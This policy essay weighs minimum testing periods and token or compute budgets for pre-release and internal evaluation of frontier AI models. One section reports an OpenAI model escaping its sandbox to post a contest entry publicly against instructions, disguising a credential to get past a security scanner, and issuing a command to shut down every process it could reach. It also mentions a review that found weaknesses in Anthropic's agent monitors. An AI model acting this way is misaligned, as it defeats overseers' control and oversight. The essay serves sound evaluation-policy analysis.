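Rules about release don't cover much of what companies do with their models. A developer can use a new model internally for months before selling it, including to write code and run experiments for the next one. The Substack post *Beware delaying public deployment* gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had voluntarily kept from the public for four months when the post was written. The post warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use, because the developer would keep building more capable systems while the public waited.

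Amodei's essay outlines a US law that would also cover internal use. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would carry out mandatory testing, and evaluators working inside the companies would check the companies' safety practices. The government could block a release or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

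The outline attaches its number of days to a different measure, a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The wording does not require anyone to test the model. On its own, it would also allow the company to sell the model to the public on the first day of the wait.

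Anthropic's commitment is shorter and applies only to Anthropic. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research aimed at improving future models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei described this as an experiment and said the period may grow longer. The gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 reflects the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

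Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that once AI had begun to improve itself, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the capability level that concerned him. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thought the 14-day wait was useful practice and recommended lengthening even the 60-to-90-day version.

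Anthropic has also made some delays depend on a condition. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, improve. It postponed the start of its next large training run to January and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. A condition is closer to what people care about than a number of days is. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has met these conditions, whereas anyone who knows the starting date can check whether 14 days have passed.

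### Wang's X days

Wang's proposal is the closest of these to a minimum for testing before internal use. A legislature would set a period, starting at 10 calendar days and possibly rising to 90, during which the developer could use a new checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The period would begin when the developer filed a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor.

Wang expects X to rise because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models, such as those that work in swarms, carry out long tasks, or have memory. A tester cannot learn much from a ten-day test about how an agent behaves in its third week of continuous work. Companies would accept a low starting figure more easily, but it might be out of date almost immediately. Ten calendar days contain at most eight working days, less than half of the EU's 20.

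The requirement would apply to an entire model family once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a certain absolute level of capability would be exempt, to avoid covering many harmless ones. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was not covered would face a penalty, which Wang does not specify. These provisions have the same weakness as the EU's exemption for similarly safe models, because someone must measure capability before the full tests begin.

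The auditor could make an emergency exception if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had trained a corrected model that could stop it. The exception would allow early use of that one checkpoint for that purpose. The body that set the rule would then confirm or revoke the exception.

Developers could keep training a checkpoint during its waiting period. Wang considered blocking this too but decided against it, partly because developers might respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. She also worried that research ideas would pile up during the delay and allow a sudden jump afterwards. The drawback of allowing continued training is that the developer may have a newer and more capable version by the end of the wait than the one the testers have been examining. That version would need its own wait before the developer could use it.

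Wang's proposal is a specific form of an older idea from the AI Futures Project, which would let companies use an AI in their AI research only if it had been trained at least nine months earlier. Nine months is about three times the top of Wang's range. A delay that long makes more sense as a way to slow development than as an estimate of how long testing takes.

### Slowing development and securing tests

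Amodei compared his waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", referring to the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Such a wait succeeds if it delays the next generation of models, but a testing minimum succeeds only if evaluators learn something about the current one. A minimum therefore has to specify who gets access, to which version and with what resources, and it has to bar the developer from starting the use in question until the results are in.

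If a minimum is meant to secure testing, there is some reason to let a developer proceed early once evaluators have done everything the safety claim requires, but doing so would defeat the purpose of a minimum meant to slow development, however good the tests were.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly less capable than the new one.

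This criticism applies to the wait as a way to slow AI development, and it is not an argument against using the same period for tests. Sixty calendar days contain about 43 working days, roughly twice the EU's figure and 14 times what UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. Even Anthropic's 14 days contain ten working days. If external evaluators had good access from the first day, a wait that hardly slowed AI development could still greatly improve testing. Amodei's outline includes both mandatory testing and a waiting period, so a legislature could require the tests to take place during the wait.

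### Numbers for compute

None of the figures above is an amount of testing compute or a number of tokens. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but this threshold helps determine which models need testing, not how much testing they get.

Lifland favors maximum limits on the computing that companies may use for AI research and development. If a law counted testing as research, these limits could discourage it, because a long evaluation of an AI agent can use a lot of computing. A legislature that adopted such a limit would need to exempt safety tests or reserve part of the allowance for them. Reserving a fixed part would in effect create a minimum budget for testing, though a developer could still spend it on tests that revealed very little.

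## Days as a measure of testing

Most of the figures in these rules and proposals are in days, probably because days are easy to check. But "ten days of testing" can mean several things.

### Four kinds of day

Calendar days include weekends and holidays. Business days exclude them, so ten calendar days contain six to eight business days, depending on the starting day, or fewer if a holiday falls on a weekday. Days of usable access count only the days when the evaluator could properly test the right model. Evaluator-days multiply people by days, so five people working for four days make 20 evaluator-days.

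Suppose a developer gives two evaluators ten calendar days each, starting on a Monday. The first evaluator has six staff and working access from the first morning. The second has two staff and doesn't receive its login details until Wednesday. The following Monday, the developer replaces the second evaluator's model with the checkpoint it plans to release, which leaves three working days to test that version.

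| Invented example | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 10 | 10 |
| Business days | 8 | 8 |
| Days of usable access | 8 | 3 |
| Evaluator-days | 48 | 16 |
| Evaluator-days with the right model | 48 | 6 |

The developer could truthfully report ten days of external testing in both cases, although the first evaluator had eight times as much staff time with the right model. The second evaluator's earlier work still had some value, since any bugs it fixed in its own software stay fixed.

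Evaluator-days are more informative than calendar days, but still a poor guide to what a team will find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a review in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The review took only about 15 evaluator-days but found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, partly because the reviewer could work with Anthropic's internal systems. Counting evaluator-days also makes 40 people working for one day equal to two people working for four weeks, even though the 40 people could not read the transcripts of runs that hadn't finished by the end of that day.

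### The argument for a minimum in days

The case for a minimum number of days starts with the fact that testing steps have to happen in order. An evaluator can't fix a fault in its agent software until an early run exposes it. It has to wait for a failed run to end before diagnosing it, and should diagnose it before repeating it. The developer can't strengthen a weak safeguard until it learns of the weakness. Extra staff and computers can speed up each step, but they can't make the steps happen at the same time.

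Much of the work between runs also takes people's time. UK AISI needed one or two weeks for its quick tests. If the tests themselves took three days, quality checks and reporting took the other two to seven business days.

When time runs short, evaluators are unlikely to drop the scored runs, because without scores they have little to report. It is easier to skip reading transcripts or repeating odd results, but these checks are how evaluators catch their mistakes. Many of these mistakes make a model look weaker than it is, so a rushed test may well miss a dangerous ability. It can also cause a false alarm if nobody has time to repeat a surprising result.

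Charnock and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper on external access, say that evaluators with one to three weeks can use basic prompting, existing attack methods and public benchmarks. This can reveal obvious vulnerabilities and give a rough idea of what the model can do, but evaluators will have little confidence in the results. With longer windows, such as the EU's 20 business days, they think evaluators can design tests for the particular model, debug them, and repeat them often enough to get statistically sound results. Evaluators are then more likely to find hidden capabilities. But the developer has to supervise the work for longer and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much in those weeks that evaluators test something quite different from what the developer releases.

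Charnock and colleagues based these judgments on earlier literature and public reports, not on an experiment comparing what the same team found with one week and then four weeks of access to a model. They also assume that staffing stays constant, so a longer window always provides more expert hours. This is reasonable when comparing two windows for one evaluator, but it may not hold between evaluators. For example, five testers working for one week provide 25 evaluator-days, more than the 20 provided by one tester working for four weeks.

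Better access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, the developer could let evaluators see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in 100, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one at least once. An evaluator who sees the probabilities may need far fewer attempts to estimate the rate. This works best for short answers. In a long agent task, the result depends on thousands of choices and on how the computer responds to them, so the evaluator still has to run the task. Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators typically need more time to use extra access, which limits how far access can replace days.

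### What automation changes

Automation is the best reason to doubt this argument. A test campaign of 500 four-hour runs would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, if the runs were done one after another, but only 20 hours if 100 ran at once. A team that has written and debugged its tests in advance might therefore finish in two days what took it 20 days when it had to build everything from scratch. A 20-day minimum would make that team wait for no good reason, and it would become less appropriate as tools improved.

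AI can also do some of the work between runs, as Claude has for Anthropic. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. If people have to check the AI's work, they lose some of the time it saves.

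Ready-made tests have limits too. UK AISI warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and considered it an open question how often its quick tests would miss something slower ones would catch. Tests also go out of date as models improve, so a team that was well prepared last year may have to build new ones. In November 2026, METR staff reported that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

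### A worked schedule

The time automation saves depends on how much of the schedule is spent running tests. The schedule below compares two four-person teams, using invented numbers chosen to fit UK AISI's rough ranges. One team has its tests ready and receives an update to a coding assistant it has tested before. The other receives the first model it has seen that can work alone for days, and has to build most of its tests after it gets access.

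| Stage | Familiar model (business days) | New kind of model (business days) | Would more computers shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect and check the model version | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Adapt or build tests and agent software | 0.5 | 6 | Hardly |
| Do early runs and fix bugs | 1 | 4 | A little |
| Do the scored runs | 0.5 | 3 | Yes for many short runs, no for one long run |
| Read transcripts and diagnose failures | 1.5 | 4 | No, though AI readers might |
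| Repeat runs after fixes | 0.5 | 3 | Yes for many short runs, no for one long run |
| Write up and check the findings | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| **Total until the report** | **6** | **23** | |
| Developer responds, team retests | 2 | 3 | A little |
| **Total before release** | **8** | **26** | |

Even with unlimited computers, the prepared team would need about five days to produce its report, because it would save little more than the one day it spends on scored and repeated runs. It could deliver a set of scores after two days, but only by skipping the debugging, transcripts and repeat runs and cutting a day from the write-up. The objection is right that a prepared team can quickly produce numbers that used to take weeks, but in two days the team would have to leave out most of the work needed to judge whether those numbers are reliable.

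More computers would help the second team even less, because each of its runs lasts three days no matter how many it starts at once. AI might help more. If it halved the time needed to build tests, fix bugs and read transcripts, the team could report after 16 business days instead of 23.

No single number of days suits both teams. A minimum of ten business days would give the prepared team four more days than it needs and leave the other team 13 days short. A 20-day minimum would give the prepared team 14 days more than it needs and still leave the other team three short.

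Evaluators can do some of this work before their testing window opens. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier one similar enough to the model the developer plans to release, although it did not yet know how to define "similar enough". This seems most promising for updates. An earlier version of a new kind of model may lack the ability that evaluators most need to test.

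A team may also misjudge which schedule it needs, because old tests can make a new kind of model seem similar to earlier ones. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When some OpenAI staff were allowed to use the model under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

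Earlier models generally stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The new model often kept looking for a way out. In one case, OpenAI had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model took an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its entry publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it.

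In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a login credential so the scanner would not recognize it. It did not hide this from the user, and it explained in both its comments and its written reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that judged one action at a time could easily miss the combined effect of the steps.

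OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to do better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model could reach on a machine, which timed out before it took effect. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

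OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so developers should also begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. This conclusion suits a company that wants to deploy its models. OpenAI also did not publish how many failures it saw or how long the original tests took. But the account is fairly unflattering to OpenAI, which makes the failures it reports easier to believe.

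More days of the same tests would probably not have helped much. According to OpenAI, tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss what a more persistent model does. The sandbox escape took only an hour, so it could have happened even in a testing period as short as the three working days UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. To catch it, evaluators would have needed a task that put an obstacle in the model's way and let it keep trying.

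Other failures may appear only after days of work. If a model forgets an instruction on the fifth day, a test that ends on the fourth will not show it. Suppose each run lasts five days and the evaluator needs three rounds: one to find bugs, one to score, and one to repeat after fixes. The runs alone take 15 days, and people need more time between rounds to read the results. In general, *k* rounds of runs lasting *L* days each need a window of at least *k* × *L* days. Starting 1,000 copies at once would give a better estimate of how often the model fails but would not shorten the window. The run days can be calendar days, since the model can work through the weekend.

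Replaying past failures is quicker, but OpenAI cautioned that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time. Evaluators also can't replay a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

### People who need practice

Some tests measure what people can do with a model's help, and these take time because people have to learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 novices were to attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The main tasks modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed them all, compared with 5 of the 76 without. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although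 this difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

Thirty-nine working days is nearly twice the EU's figure, even without counting recruitment and analysis, and it may still have been too short. Hong and colleagues suggested that future studies might need to give participants more time to finish, and that four hours of training might not have been enough for people to learn to use the models well.

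In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours for the longest of a set of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models often did better still alone, so the novices were evidently not getting everything they could from the models. Somebody who practiced for months might get more.

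Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, similarly argues that a study may underestimate what real attackers could do if it ends during "warmup time", while participants are still getting oriented. Attackers often have longer to prepare than a testing window would allow. Zhang cites terrorism data in which only about one in five cases with usable timing involved ten days of planning or less.

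The evidence that practice matters is weaker than the argument for it. Zhang gives no measurements of warmup time. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and people with previous AI experience did not clearly benefit more from the models. Participants' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect of practice, but it gives little reason to assume a large one.

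Longer studies also give the model more time to change. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, and warned that a three-month study could be "comparing apples and oranges". Hong's participants received GPT-5 partway through their trial. When the results came out in February 2026, the newest model in the trial was six months old.

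A study this long cannot realistically fit between the end of a model's training and its release. UK AISI's more practical use for such studies was to work out what level of ability should cause concern, then track it in new models with quicker tests. The human study could then take place outside the testing window, but evaluators would need one recent enough to help them interpret the quick tests.

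### When more days mean better testing

More days are most likely to mean better testing when the work cannot go any faster, either because each run is long or because people have to diagnose one result before they can produce the next. If the same team tests two similar models with the same access, one for a week and the other for three, the three-week evaluation is probably better. Comparing different evaluators by days is much harder, because one may have spent months preparing and another may have two staff. If the tests measure the wrong behavior, extra days add very little unless the evaluators use them to design better tests.

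A rule based on days would work better if it measured testers' work in business days of usable access and set a separate minimum, in calendar time, for the longest test run. Without that minimum, testers could spend twenty business days running only ten-minute tests on a model that its developer expects to work for a week.

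## Compute and tokens as a measure of testing

The amount of computing done in a day of testing can vary widely. An evaluator running 1,000 copies of a model at once can process more tokens in a morning than an evaluator running one copy can in a month. A minimum set in tokens or compute would measure that work more directly than a minimum number of days. Evaluators already have to choose token limits for their tests, and these limits greatly affect the results of some tests but hardly affect others.

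### Four different budgets

Suppose a rule required 25 billion tokens of testing. Any of these invented campaigns would comply:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Token limit per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 50 million | 25 billion |
| 100 | 50 | 5 million | 25 billion |
| 500 | 50 | 1 million | 25 billion |

Runs of 50 million tokens could show whether a model can complete a job that takes a person a full day. Runs of one million tokens would probably cut off every attempt at such a job, but 50 of them on each of 500 tasks would measure much more accurately how reliably the model completes short tasks.

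The number of tokens per run determines how long the model can keep working on one attempt, including exploring, checking its work and recovering from mistakes. Extra tokens help only if the agent software can use them. A model can read only so much text at once, so in a long run the software has to periodically replace older text with a summary, a step called compaction.

Each run gives the model a fresh start on a task. More runs per task can reveal an ability that shows up only occasionally, and they make the estimated success rate more precise.

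The token budget for the whole campaign has to cover every run on every task, including debugging and repeats. A larger total lets evaluators test more kinds of task, but it does not show whether any single run was long enough.

Evaluators can also use compute to train the model further before the scored runs, either to remove refusals or to give it practice at a kind of task. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it assessed how well the model would withstand tampering. According to Zhang, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. A minimum number of test tokens would not require evaluators to do any of this work.

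### What happens to scores when the budget rises

The clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes an experiment with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities. Each organization ran some of its private tasks on models released before and during November 2025, with much higher limits than usual (50 million tokens per run at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular). Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of UK AISI's tasks. Older and newer models both improved, but the newer ones made better use of the extra tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the true rates precisely, and that results might differ in other fields.

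*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked at other fields. The authors, most of whom work at UK AISI, ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five of the ten runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. The table shows how much the average score rose between the highest limit that evaluators usually set and the limit in this study.

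| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens per run) | Limit in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
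| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are partly due to their high starting points. UK AISI, summarizing this research in July, reported that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. A minimum of one million tokens would therefore have missed much of that improvement, while going from 16 million to 30 million added almost nothing. HealthBench scores, by contrast, had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. UK AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a model answering a medical question has little to check against. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models.

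METR found something similar with software tasks. In November 2025, it gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run, the most METR had ever used, and found only modest gains beyond five million.

In cybersecurity, however, scores had not levelled off at the highest token limits. McFadyen and colleagues reused UK AISI's earlier cyber results, so their analysis doesn't independently confirm the March findings, but it covers more models. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 short tasks, and three of five were still improving at 100 million on The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack.

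*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, takes the opposite view, that returns diminish and performance plateaus past a certain number of tokens. UK AISI's results do show diminishing returns. If every doubling adds the same amount, going from 50 million to 100 million tokens adds no more than going from five million to ten million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens. However, a curve of that shape never plateaus. MIRI's evidence is a trend line through the ten best-scoring models at each level of compute, so different points on the line may represent different models. Raising the token limit for one model on the same tasks is a better test, and it shows a plateau on some benchmarks and none so far on others.

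The token budget can also change the figures that people use to judge risk. UK AISI estimated the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. The estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

Readers often can't find out what token limit a benchmark test used. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report benchmark results, including research papers, developers' system cards and announcements, and public leaderboards. They found no token limit in 42 and no number of runs per task in 34. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview gave a limit of one million tokens per task for TerminalBench, but all six models in the study were still improving on that benchmark at ten million tokens.

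Comparing two results requires knowing the agent software as well as the token limit. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new agent software, it compared five models on the same tasks in both versions. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old version. o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes with the old version and 78 minutes with the new one.

### At least one success in k runs

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each run. One run fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

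1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, this gives about a 10% chance of at least one success in five runs, 64% in 50 runs and 95% in 150. An evaluator who tried the task five times, a common number in the studies above, would most likely conclude that the model couldn't do it, even though an attacker willing to try 150 times would almost certainly succeed.

The formula is accurate only if runs are independent, an assumption that fails in several ways. An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time across 100 tasks. If its chance is 2% on every task, 50 runs of each would produce at least one success on about 64 tasks. If it instead always solves two tasks and never solves the others, 50 runs of each would produce successes on only those two.

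The same problem makes it hard to choose between long and short runs. UK AISI described a hypothetical model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens and a 30% rate at 50 million. With 100 million tokens to spend on one task, an evaluator could do 50 short runs or two long ones. The formula gives a 92% chance of at least one success for the short runs and 51% for the long ones. But if the 5% comes from a few easy tasks that the model always solves quickly, 50 short runs of a harder task will all fail, and only the long runs could succeed.

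McFadyen and colleagues tested this tradeoff by comparing one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the share by only three percentage points on average, and three of the newer models did worse with the short runs. Starting over helps with questions that have short answers, but tasks that require many steps need a run long enough to complete them.

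Runs can also share a cause of failure. If the agent software cuts off part of the instructions, the evaluator learns little more from 150 failed runs than from one. Earlier attempts can also improve later ones. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers to Humanity's Last Exam were correct, further attempts within the same run added 25 points to the score, compared with nine when the models got no feedback.

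An attacker may get less out of repeated runs than an evaluator does. A test network is reset before each run, but the defenders of a real network may notice the first attempt and block the second. The attacker also has to recognize which run succeeded, which is easy only if a program can check the result. Research cited in METR's (2026) review of capability measures found that, without such a check, common methods of picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred attempts.

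### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, UK AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens rose with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to two times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and new models are most likely to differ from old ones on those tasks.

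UK AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a one-week task takes billions. This seems to rise faster than the fitted curve. With an exponent of 1 or less, a 40-hour task should need at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which would normally mean tens or hundreds of millions. I would treat the figure for a week as very rough.

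Benchmark designers have had to keep raising their token limits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allowed 100,000 tokens per problem on FrontierMath in mid-2025 and one million by that November. MirrorCode, which it built with METR, asks models to recreate existing programs without seeing the source code. In the original paper, Epoch AI allowed one billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs. The current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days. It covers 30 tasks with three runs each, so one model could use up to 900 billion tokens. The Decoder reported that a single run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. A testing minimum based on FrontierMath's mid-2025 limit would be a hundred-thousandth of the current limit for one MirrorCode run.

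However, newer models don't always need more tokens. On four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues measured this, newer models used fewer output tokens than older ones on tasks they could solve. Most of the progress came from solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more compute because it takes on bigger jobs or because it uses more on a job of the same size. If jobs are getting bigger, the minimum should rise with the length of the task. If models are using more compute on the same job, the minimum for old tasks should rise too. A single minimum for all tasks can be both too low for new tasks and wastefully high for old ones.

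Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same work, sometimes for trivial reasons. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's API did not let it request several candidate responses at once, so its agent software used more tokens per action. METR set its 32-million-token limit for the model partly for this reason. Under a rule that counted tokens, the extra tokens would have counted as more testing.

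### Tokens, operations and money

A minimum could instead be stated in operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs, or in money.

Tokens are the easiest measure to check because the evaluator's logs record them, but a rule has to specify which ones count. An agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at nearly every step, so a run of 50 million total tokens may contain far fewer tokens of new text. McFadyen and colleagues counted everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning, but some of the published limits they compared covered only output.

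Measuring testing in operations would let regulators compare it with training, for which the EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter, or weight, that it uses. A run of 100 million tokens on a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, so it would take 500,000 such runs to match the threshold. An operations figure is hard for outsiders to verify, because developers of closed models often don't disclose parameter counts. The figure is also higher for a large model than for a small one, even when the tests are identical.

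Money is the most natural unit for comparing an evaluator with an attacker, and it can include costs other than tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for instance, set dollar limits for AI security agents and included the price of some of the paid tools they used. But it is hard to decide which price to use. The writer Drew Breunig put the cost of UK AISI's 100-million-token attempts with Mythos Preview at $12,500 each. Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this applies the price of output tokens, $125 per million, to every token. Input tokens cost $25 per million, so a run made up entirely of input would cost $2,500. UK AISI later reported that a run of the same size with a Claude Opus model cost roughly $85. The models are different, but a nearly 150-fold gap between the estimate and the reported cost suggests that a minimum set in money would need very precise accounting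 rules.

Prices also change quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year. A $10,000 minimum would therefore buy more testing of a given kind each year, while a minimum set in tokens would still require the same number of tokens. But much of the fall can come from cheaper new models matching the scores of older ones, so testing the newest and most expensive model may not get 13 times cheaper each year.

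I think a rule should set a minimum number of tokens per run and runs per task, because an auditor can check both. Money is more useful for working out how high those minimums should be.

### Spending until the plateau

One way to avoid a fixed number is to require evaluators to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. UK AISI is working on a similar approach and wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

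Such a rule needs a definition of "stops rising". McFadyen and colleagues compare the score *y* at the highest budget tested, *B*, with the score at half that budget:

growth = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀(2)

This is the gain, in percentage points, that a tenfold increase in tokens would bring if the score kept rising at the same rate. They call growth weak if this gain is below one point, which means the last doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 points, since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3. They use this threshold only to describe their results, but a regulator could adopt it as a stopping rule.

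Such a rule could fail badly on The Last Ones. No model completed the whole attack with less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who scored only completed attacks and tried 2.5, five, ten and 20 million would have recorded zero every time. With no growth between runs, an evaluator following the rule would have stopped just before the first success became possible. Scoring partial progress would help, because a model that gets further with each doubling is clearly not stuck. UK AISI does this on The Last Ones, which it divides into 32 steps, but many tasks have no obvious intermediate steps to score.

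A score can also level off because the test has no harder tasks left. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in its set of short cyber challenges, with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest of these takes a person 12 hours. More tokens could hardly have raised the score, but we can't infer anything from this about tasks that take a person a week.

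The opposite problem is a score that never levels off. METR notes that a score "at the plateau" isn't well defined in that case. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, the rule would have required more than 50 million tokens per run for all ten models, without indicating where to stop. A regulator would have to set a maximum, which means choosing a fixed number after all.

A plateau is also hard to detect with few runs. On TerminalBench, each of McFadyen and colleagues' curves is based on 430 runs, and two extra successes in the second half of the budget would push growth above one point. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, a single late success would be enough. *Beyond Success Rate* doubled the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per task on a cybersecurity benchmark. The score rose by 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9, which is consistent with a plateau,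 a sizable improvement, or a decline.

Even a real plateau may apply to only one budget, such as tokens per run, and not to another, such as the number of runs. HealthBench scores barely changed when a single run got more tokens, but splitting the budget into ten runs raised the share of conversations with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. A stopping rule based only on tokens per run would have ended the test long before this gain appeared.

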